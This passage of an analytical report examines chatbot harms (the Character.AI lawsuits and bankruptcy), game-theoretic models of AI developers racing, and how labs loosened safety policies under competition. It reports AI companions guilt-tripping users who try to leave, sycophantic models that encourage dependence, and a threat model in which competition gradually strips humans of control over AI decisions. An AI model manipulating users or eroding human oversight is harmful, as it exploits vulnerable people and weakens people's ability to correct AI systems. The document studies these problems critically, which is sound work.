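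No court tested these allegations in the family lawsuits that settled. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. A settlement is weak evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid a trial whether or not it expects to lose. In a similar case over the death of Adam Raine, OpenAI gave a different account of the cause, which no court has established either. According to the think tank AEI, OpenAI pointed to problems he already had and said ChatGPT had directed him to people or crisis services more than 100 times.

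The 120 minutes a day is heavy use, but we can't infer from it what the company trained its models to maximise or how the use affected people. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot might have made them so, or they might use it more because they were already lonely. With more than two million US accounts registered to under-18s, some users would come to harm even if the product had no effect. But a product could also seriously harm a small group of vulnerable users without changing the average outcome across all users.

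The company's ban on under-18s in November 2025 might provide better evidence. Researchers with access to health records could compare heavy users just below the age limit with those just above it. The comparison would underestimate the chatbot's effect if the younger users moved to another one.

Some teenagers valued Character.AI. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* is based on an analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in the product's official online community. The teenagers described using characters for comfort and for creative projects, including a story that ran to three books. Enthusiasts are more likely than unhappy users to join such a community, so the posts cannot show how common these benefits are. However, a ban removes the benefits along with any harm.

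Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Long conversations were also expensive to provide. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for profit as well as for users' welfare.

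The company's failure doesn't end the product. A new company has bid for the app and plans to keep it running, and a judge is due to consider the sale from 7 December. State attorneys general object that the sale contract doesn't require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data. Some of the chats describe self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and few people who confided in a character can have expected a bankruptcy court to decide who would own their chats.

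### Flattery and habit

Experiments can better separate cause from correlation, at least for milder harms. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

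This is the most direct evidence that users can reward behaviour that harms them, because the same flattery caused both the approval and the harm. But the experiments measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, so they can't show whether people went on to lose friends or whether the effect fades.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Roughly four in ten replies discouraged users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In controlled chats, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment. A company that measured only session length would count these replies as a success, even though some of the tactics made people more inclined to leave the app for good.

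Evidence on long-term use is weaker. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025, randomly assigning them to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation. One user told 404 Media that they spent eight hours on chatbots on days meant for work, and regenerated answers until a good one came up, as if playing a slot machine. Researchers can use such accounts to decide what to measure, but not to estimate how many people are affected.

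### How competition could erode human control

A larger worry is that competition could gradually take decisions away from people, even if nobody wants that. Dan Hendrycks makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and Paul Christiano reaches a related conclusion in the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Their arguments fit together as follows:

1. Companies differ in how much they let AI decide and how closely people check it.
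2. Checking costs time and money. If a person must approve every decision, a system that could make thousands an hour has to wait.
3. Companies that check less can charge less or move faster, so they gain customers and investment.
4. Other companies copy them or shrink, and developers base new systems on those that sold best.
5. A growing share of decisions escapes human control, although nobody chose this for society as a whole.
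6. People lose the skills and institutions they would need to take the decisions back.

Hendrycks compares this to natural selection, which needs only variation, a way for traits to persist, and differences in success. The process doesn't require an AI system to want power.

Christiano argues that people might not notice, because it is easier to train AI to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to raise reported satisfaction than to improve lives. Managers and voters would see steady improvement in the reports they rely on while understanding less of what was happening. Attempts to fix this could fail because people would judge the fixes by similar measures.

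Even a modest growth advantage compounds. If firms with half the market had a person approve every important decision, and the other firms grew 10% a year faster because they didn't, the firms without approval would hold 72% of the market after 10 years and 87% after 20, even if no firm changed its policy. But their advantage would disappear if accidents, lawsuits and departing customers shrank those firms by about 9% a year.

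The first three steps are ordinary economics wherever checking costs more than it saves. The fourth has a small analogy in Vaid's agents, which copied what the system had accepted. The last two are forecasts, though at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, finds the fifth plausible. It expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where AI agents outcompete people on speed or cost.

### Why control might survive

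*Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, questions the wider argument that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity's future. One of its objections is that similar reasoning would imply that people lose control of the world to corporations, which pursue narrow goals, can do far more than any individual and face strong competition. That has not happened, so superhuman ability and selection for profit are not enough to make loss of control inevitable.

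The comparison is useful but leaves out that corporations depend on employees, who can refuse an order, report a crime or leave. If AI takes over their jobs, that check weakens just as the companies become more capable. Grace's objection is stronger against the claim that people will lose control than against the claim that they will find it harder to keep.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the second and third steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that control often makes commercial sense, because a system that its owner cannot control is too unreliable for most business uses. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, and organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They accept that races to the bottom happen, but think they are a familiar problem that governments can handle one industry at a time. In self-driving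 cars, one of their examples, Uber and Cruise ran into trouble after accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding.

Their case is strong for cars, because a crash is visible and people can usually trace it to a company, which then bears the kind of loss that cancelled the advantage in the worked example. The case is much weaker for a chatbot that makes its users slightly worse at settling arguments, since the user may never notice and the other person in the argument isn't a customer. The expectation of slow adoption also looks doubtful in software, where Vaid notes a sharp rise in the use of agent teams in 2026.

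Character.AI's bankruptcy partly supports both sides. As Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, lawsuits and costs bankrupted a company whose users spent two hours a day on its app. But this took about five years, and the app may survive under a new owner.

The two views also lead to different predictions. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies would keep people in charge wherever unreliable AI would lose them business, even without new laws. If Hendrycks is right, companies would drop human approval first where it slows them down most and where the harm from mistakes falls on other people. Regulators could test these predictions by asking companies in several industries what share of important decisions a person still reviews, how long each review takes and how often the reviewer overrules the system.

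## How to tell when competition makes developers less careful

Whether a company drops a safety check often depends on what it expects its rivals to do. People call this a race, a word that covers several situations needing different remedies. In some, a company cuts corners whatever its rivals do, so a promise to be careful does little unless somebody can punish companies that break it. In others, each company would be careful if it could be sure that the rest were, so reliable information about what the others are doing might be enough. Sometimes a company would be just as careless without rivals, so an agreement between competitors would achieve nothing.

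Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to tell these situations apart.

### Two firms that can wait or rush

Suppose two firms are each about to release a powerful model. Each can wait until its safety tests are finished, or rush. If both wait, they split the market and earn 50 each. If only one rushes, it earns 80 and leaves 20 to the other, with a 10% chance of a disaster. If both rush, they split the market again and earn 50 each, with a 15% chance of disaster. A disaster costs each firm an amount D, whoever caused it. (All these figures are invented.)

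| What one firm can expect | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| If it waits | 50 | 20 − 0.10 × D |
| If it rushes | 80 − 0.10 × D | 50 − 0.15 × D |

When the rival waits, rushing brings in 30 more and adds 10 percentage points of risk, so a developer gains by rushing if D is below 300. When the rival rushes, rushing still brings in 30 more but adds only 5 percentage points of risk, so the developer gains by rushing if D is below 600. This gives three ranges for D: below 300, between 300 and 600, and above 600.

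| Loss to each firm (D) | What each firm does | What could make both wait |
|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | Rushes, whatever the other does | A binding rule, or a bigger loss for a firm that rushes |
| 300 to 600 | Waits only if it expects the other to wait | Good evidence that the other is waiting |
| Above 600 | Waits, whatever the other does | Nothing more |

When D is in its lowest range, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing but both end up worse off than if neither had. With D at 200, both firms rush and can expect 20 each, instead of the 50 each they could have had if neither had rushed. The two chatbot companies that trained harder for return visits were in the same position.

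When D is between 300 and 600, the firms face a coordination game called a stag hunt. With D at 400, a firm whose rival waits gets 50 by waiting and 40 by rushing, so it waits. If the rival rushes, the firm can expect to lose 10 by rushing and 20 by waiting, so it rushes too. Either outcome can therefore persist once both firms expect it.

The reassurance a firm needs varies a lot within this range. When D is 500, a firm waits if it thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to wait. That threshold rises to 50% when D is 400 and about 82% when D is 330. A public pledge that persuades a firm to wait when D is 500 may therefore fail when D is 330.

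D is the loss a firm expects to bear, which may be far less than the harm to society. If a disaster would cost each firm 200 and everyone else 5,000, both firms still rush. Together they earn 100 before any disaster, while the public bears an expected loss of 750. Liability is one way to raise D.

The firms may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one expects to lose 200 in a disaster and the other 400. The first rushes whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, prefers to rush as well. A single firm that worries little about the danger can therefore lead a more worried one to rush, so a regulator should look at the least worried developer, not the average.

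The middle range exists only because the second firm to rush adds less risk than the first. If the chance of disaster when both rush were 25% instead of 15%, the second firm would add 15 points instead of 5. With D between 200 and 300, each firm would then want to rush only if the other waited. In this game of chicken, reassuring a firm that its rival is waiting gives it a reason to rush.

### When speed is worth the risk

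In the two-firm game, speed adds no value because the market is worth 100 in every case. In practice, speed can have value, for instance if a useful product arrives sooner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this value in a model of a race for dominance in a field of AI.

In the model, two developers work through a fixed number of steps, acting safely or unsafely at each one. Safe work costs extra, while unsafe work avoids that cost and, in the main example, is 1.5 times as fast. Each step brings in a little income, and the first developer to finish wins a large prize. A developer that always acts unsafely risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Over time, developers copy whichever of three strategies has done best: always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safely and then match the rival's previous action.

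When the prize is close and large, the results follow from simple arithmetic. If the prize is worth 1 per step of work at normal speed, two safe developers who share it get 0.5 each per step. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so each gets 0.75 per step, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Two developers are therefore better off as a pair being safe only if the chance of a setback is above 33%.

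But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5 per step before setbacks. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, a developer does better by being safe only if the chance of a setback is above 78%. If unsafe developers work at *s* times the normal speed, the two limits are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between the limits, developers act unsafely, although they would all do better if they all acted safely. Han and his co-authors call this the dilemma zone and argue for regulation there. Above it, in the compliance zone, fear of a setback is enough to make developers act safely. Below it, in the innovation zone, developers act unsafely and are better off for it, so a rule that slowed them down would do more harm than good. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least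 one unsafe developer enters and wins.

Developers' incentives change when the prize is far away. In one version, the race takes a million steps instead of 100, so developers live mainly on the income from each step. They share an income of 4, and safety costs each of them 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per step, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each before setbacks. If nobody inspects them, the pair does better by being unsafe as long as the chance of a setback is below half, but developers may still settle on safety. Han and colleagues conclude that a government might then want to encourage risk-taking. Developers' beliefs about how close the finish is can therefore matter as much as the danger itself.

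These limits don't show how much risk the public should accept. The model measures welfare by what the racers earn, so a 30% chance of ruin falls in the innovation zone. An investor who can lose only a stake in one company might reasonably accept that chance, but it would be absurd to accept it for a disaster that kills people who had no part in the race. Han and his co-authors also tested a version in which the racers share one another's setbacks, and the limits for a close prize stayed the same, but that version still leaves out harm to everyone else.

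The model also understates how much a developer can gain from caution, because it gives a safe developer none of the prize even when a setback ruins its unsafe rival. If the safe developer won the prize in those cases, the upper limit in the main example would fall from 78% to about 54%. Waymo's expansion after its rivals' accidents suggests that a careful company can sometimes win this way.

### When to release a new product

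One way to tell whether competition caused an early release is to compare it with what the same firms would do if they decided together. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) makes this comparison in a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product immediately, or test it in the first period and release it in the second if the test finds no fault. An early release shows whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If it is safe, the firm keeps more than half the market when a rival arrives later. The two products may also share flaws, because developers build their models by similar methods.

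In the simplest case, the test is perfect. Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Releasing early loses 0.10 on average in the first period, so two firms deciding together would wait for the test.

A firm deciding alone also considers the lead it would gain. If an early firm keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%, the lead is worth 0.30, but only if both products prove safe. With unrelated flaws, both are safe about 20% of the time, so the lead is worth about 0.06 on average. With identical flaws, both are safe 45% of the time, so the lead is worth 0.135 on average.

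The firm compares the value of the lead with the loss from going early, which is 0.10 if it goes early alone and 0.05 if the rival also goes early and they share the market. If the lead is worth 0.135, the firm does better by going early whatever the rival does. If the lead is worth 0.06, the firm does better by going early only if the rival does too, which Choi and his co-authors call a race driven by the fear of missing out.

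| Share an early firm keeps | Unrelated flaws | Identical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait |
| 70% | Both wait | Either both wait or both rush |
| 80% | Either both wait or both rush | Both rush |

These are the same three ranges as in the two-firm game. Less obviously, shared flaws give firms more reason to get ahead, because they make rival products more likely to succeed or fail together. A firm has little need to get ahead of a rival whose product is likely to fail when its own succeeds. But if both products will probably succeed together, the firms will have to divide the market, and an early lead determines how they divide it.

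Weaker tests can produce the opposite problem, in which fewer firms release early than would maximise their combined profit. When rival products have similar flaws, a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's, so each may hope that the other releases first.

Choi and colleagues find that one regime gives way to another as the risk grows. If an unsafe release costs a firm as much as a safe one earns in a period, both periods count equally and an early firm keeps 80% of the market:

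- below a 50% chance that a product is unsafe, firms release early whether they compete or not;
- from 50% to about 62%, competition can cause a race to the bottom;
- from about 62% to 73%, it can cause too little early release;
- above 73%, nobody releases early in either case.

With a 60% share, the distortion changes from too much haste to too little at about 55%. On either side of that point, whether the distortion appears depends on how good the tests are and how similar the products' flaws are.

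The percentages are high because the assumed loss is small. If an unsafe release cost the firm 99 times what a safe one earns in a period, an immediate release would become unprofitable at a risk of 1% instead of 50%. An official can use this model for the order of the regimes, but not for the percentages.

"Too little" also means too little for the firms' profits. If a disaster would harm society far more than it would harm the firms, and later benefits don't greatly outweigh present ones, society is also better off when no firm releases early. But when the risk is low, a release may be far too early for the public even though competition did not speed it up.

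This model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product, which is reasonable for a chatbot running on a company's own servers but not for an AI system that anyone has been able to download and copy. It also assumes that firms can't spend money on making their products safer, although competition would often affect that spending first.

### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. More speed improves its chance of being first, while more safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays its arrival at AGI.

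When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort that firms put into speed. With one equal rival, putting in 10% more effort raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, an increase of about 5%. With nine equal rivals, the same change raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, an increase of about 9%. Moving an engineer from safety to speed therefore improves a firm's chance by a larger proportion in a crowded race, and doesn't improve it at all if the firm has no rivals. This doesn't settle whether fewer firms would be safer in practice.

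The model also has a critical market size. Above it, the expected value of reaching AGI, counting the risk of catastrophe, becomes negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the research published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Likewise, in the two-firm game with D at 400, two rushing firms can each expect to lose 10, but a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 20.

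This may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it. But they might also do so because they think their own company is safer than the others, or that the danger is real but small, so their warnings alone don't show that the prize has become negative.

The critical size matters for policy because the effect of extra resources on risk reverses there. Giving each firm more money or computing power always speeds up the arrival of AGI. In a market below the critical size, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Above that size, it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore lower the risk in a crowded market but raise it in a small one. Nobody has measured whether the AI industry is above or below the critical size, so this result is more a reason for caution about such limits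 than a guide to setting them.

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. This doesn't happen in a prisoner's dilemma where two firms can only wait or rush, but it is more plausible when firms can adjust their pace gradually, because a firm gains less from staying fast once its rival slows down. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided, and that they won't necessarily slow down when one firm does.

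Gan, an economist, distinguishes two reasons why developers go too fast. Each developer wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. He applies this to the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three competing developers complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace to maximise their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%.

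Removing the contest for the prize would close over 90% of that gap, or 69% if full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. These shares are lower if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaging the two orders gives 65% and 44%, respectively.

This would make the prize the better target for policy, but Gan didn't measure how strongly the prize motivates developers. He assumed the 18 months, based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and calculated how strong the contest must be to explain that speed. At that pace, one more month would reduce cumulative hazard, his running total of danger, by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger explain why a developer would pass up a reduction of 0.0075, and he attributes the rest to the contest. If developers go fast because they underestimate the danger, his calculation wrongly attributes that speed to competition.

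### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think nobody can stop the race call it a prisoner's dilemma. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is a mistake if the danger is large enough. Its example has two rivals, companies or countries, that can each build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause.

If neither rival builds, each gets 0. If one succeeds and controls the result, it gains W at the other's expense. But with probability *q*, the winner loses control and both lose X. A rival that builds while the other pauses can therefore expect (1 − *q*) × W − *q* × X. If *q* is greater than W/(W + X), this is less than the 0 it would get by pausing.

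If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the crossover is 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the crossover, the race is a coordination game in which each side would rather pause if it were sure the other would too. The crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because neither side can lose to a rival that has paused.

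The essay's main target is Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". On the essay's assumptions, that is true only if losing control of AI does no more harm than winning the race does good. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes a similar distinction using different quantities. In its model, written with countries in mind, speeding up raises a side's chance of being first but causes a loss to both sides. If speeding up raises that chance from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 100 more than being second, the expected gain is 20. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss to each side is below 20 and a coordination game if it is higher.

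A critic can accept all of the essay's payoffs and still reply, with good reason, that racing sustains itself in a coordination game just as pausing does. By the essay's own figures, a side that expects its rival to build does better by building too, unless catastrophe is certain. Whether the two sides pause therefore depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how much trust two firms may need to stop racing when each would prefer to stop if the other did. Each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change alone) ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

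Slow detection can be enough to cause a disaster, even if each firm knows the other is rational. A firm gains too little from stopping if its rival takes too long to notice and so doesn't respond in time. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that more danger can widen a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A variant of the two-firm game, in which the second firm to rush adds no risk, shows how this might work. If its rival rushes, a firm gains 30 more by rushing than by waiting, however large D is. Once D passes 500, both firms can expect a loss but rush anyway, so more danger makes the race worse without slowing it. But if D is above 300,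 a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait, so danger fails to deter a firm only when it expects its rival to rush.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so anyone who treats a rival's pace as fixed will overestimate how much they can gain by moving faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is middling, the firms may either race or pace, and when it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. These results cover only strategies that depend on the current position and not on past behaviour. The leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing, and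 its rival can see that it has paused. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

The essay is right that a shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. This matters to governments because firms in a dilemma need a penalty or another change in payoffs, while firms in a coordination game may need only inspectors they all trust. The essay is less convincing on whether the actual race has become a coordination game. In its own example, a 10% chance of catastrophe is exactly the point where the game changes, and one important developer that thought the danger much smaller could keep the others racing.

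The argument also applies poorly to everyday products. A company deciding whether to spend three more months testing a chatbot for flattery doesn't expect a loss nine times as large as its possible gain, so the prisoner's dilemma still describes its decision well.

Firms in a dilemma can still cooperate if they face each other repeatedly. Suppose that in the two-firm game with D at 200, each firm waits until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A firm that rushes first gains 10 now but loses 30 in each later round, so waiting is worthwhile if there is at least a 25% chance that each round will be followed by another. Abraham and colleagues show that this logic weakens when AGI might arrive at any moment and end the game. A firm has little reason to fear retaliation if it believes its next model will decide the race.

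Company leaders' statements can help show whether companies are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, but only if leaders are asked what they would do rather than what they would prefer. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so," which is what a firm in a coordination game would say. Amodei said he would prefer that, which fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because there mutual restraint is each company's second choice, after rushing alone. Leaders can give such answers without having to act on them, so what a company does when a rival visibly slows down is better evidence.

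### What to estimate before naming the game

Before an official calls something a race to the bottom, it is worth estimating the following, at least roughly:

1. What would the firms do if they decided together? If they would release just as early, competition isn't the cause. One clue is whether a developer with a comfortable lead tests for longer than it does when a rival is close.
2. How much does going first bring in, and how long does the advantage last? Market shares after past releases a few months apart give a starting point. So do internal forecasts of what a delay would cost.
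3. How much risk does one firm's haste add when its rivals wait, and how much when they are already rushing? A single figure for "the risk of racing" can't distinguish a coordination game from chicken.
4. What loss does each firm expect to bear itself? Insurance cover, reserves for lawsuits and internal risk estimates are more informative than speeches. The lowest figure among the important developers matters most.
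5. What does each firm believe its rivals are doing, and how soon would it notice a change? If firms can't see one another's unreleased models, promises to wait will be fragile even when everyone would like to keep them.
6. Do the firms expect to meet again? Companies that release a model every few months can punish a rival that breaks its word. Companies that expect one decisive breakthrough may not be able to.
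7. How similar are the products' likely flaws, and how good are the tests? Similar flaws make an early lead more valuable when tests are good. When tests are poor, they give each firm a reason to let others go first.
8. What do people outside the firms gain from speed, and what could they lose? The firms' own payoffs can explain their behaviour, but they can't show whether that behaviour is too risky for everyone else.

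Rough ranges are usually enough. In the two-firm game, an official who knows only that D is between 350 and 550 can conclude that credible inspection could work. If the range is 200 to 400, inspection alone may fail, so the official should also have a penalty ready.

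## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Outsiders rarely see a developer decide how long to test a model or whether to release it. They have to judge how careful the developer is from indirect evidence, and pressure from rivals is only one possible explanation for each piece of evidence.

| Sign | What it can establish | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A looser safety policy that cites rivals | What the company now permits itself, and the reason it gives | The old rule was unworkable, and rivals are a convenient excuse |
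| Less testing time before release | Staff had fewer days to find faults | Automated tests do the same work faster |
| A missing or late safety report | Outsiders cannot check the release | The company ran the tests but did not write them up |
| A resignation with a public warning | What someone with inside knowledge believes | A disagreement that most colleagues do not share |
| A delayed or cancelled release | The company gave up time or sales | The product was not good enough to sell |
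| A clean outside audit | The company followed the rules the auditor checked | The rules ask for little |

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The influence of rivals is easiest to see in companies' safety policies, because companies publish them and sometimes explain the changes they make. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities require safeguards before a model is released. The company revised the framework on 15 April 2025 and wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

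Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but OpenAI could use it only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the framework without citing rivals, so a search only for clauses about competitors would miss that change.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar clause. The company had to pause training if a new model was as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place. But a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger in that case and press the US government to regulate.

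The same reasoning applies in the two-firm game, where the second firm to rush adds less risk than the first. This reasoning makes sense for each company alone, but if every developer adopts such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the duty to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: it was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Elsewhere it put more weight on rivals. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral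 commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", according to jasonmoon-dev (2026).

The company's fear was that a careful developer would pause while careless ones carried on and set the pace. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen". It had therefore loosened the rule in anticipation of a problem with rivals, before any pause had put it behind them. The July version makes these commitments:

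| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as its lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

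"Highly capable" roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress.

The table has no row for the most awkward case, in which rivals are close and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would then "strongly consider" a pause, but it doesn't promise one. In terms of the two-firm game, it commits to waiting if it can see that the others are waiting, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether they are.

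This is the clearest documented case of competition loosening a safety rule, because Anthropic names its rivals in the rule itself. It is harder to say how much of the change they caused. Anthropic also cites a RAND report that describes the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", so a promise that strict would have failed even without competitors.

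Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy is looser, but that doesn't prove the company acts less carefully. The policy requires regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, so outsiders learn more than before. But it also leaves the company freer to continue when a report is worrying. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

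OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August 2026. In 2025 it promised to announce any adjustment it made because of a rival. If the new version keeps that promise, outsiders should be able to tell when the company makes such an adjustment.

### Tests, reports and audits

In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, responded that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It said experts still examined models in depth.

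The number of days a developer spends testing is a poor measure of its care. Automated tests can repeat thousands of known checks overnight, while experts are more likely to find a fault that nobody expected. What the company does with the findings also matters. Another month of tests would not have changed the outcome of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had already overruled the team that warned against it. An official learns more by asking how often testers request a delay and how often they get one.

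Safety reports have also been missing or late. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after making the model available, and until then outsiders had to take the model's safety on trust. Neither case shows that the company skipped its tests.

A good audit result can reassure people too much. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review that covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A company could weaken its policy and still pass such a review by following the weaker version. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give assessors employee-like access, which could let them examine more than procedure.

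### Resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had grasped it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (The Tribune, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic around the start of the month, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026).

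Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

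Marks's statement is good evidence of Anthropic's motive, since employees have little to gain by criticising their own company shortly before it sells shares to the public. It is weaker evidence of carelessness. Nobody in the quoted posts describes a test that Anthropic skipped because a rival was close, and a company can race because it thinks it is the safest competitor and still test its models thoroughly.

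Benton's charge is easier to check because it concerns resources. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic estimated that meeting its security standard would require 5–10% of its employees. A regulator could ask every developer for similar figures and see whether they fall as competition grows.

El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) counts Coxon as the twelfth person to leave OpenAI or Anthropic with a public warning since Anthropic's founding in 2021. Their grievances differ. OpenAI's head of robotics left over a Pentagon contract, while the head of Anthropic's safeguards research wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most but gave no examples.

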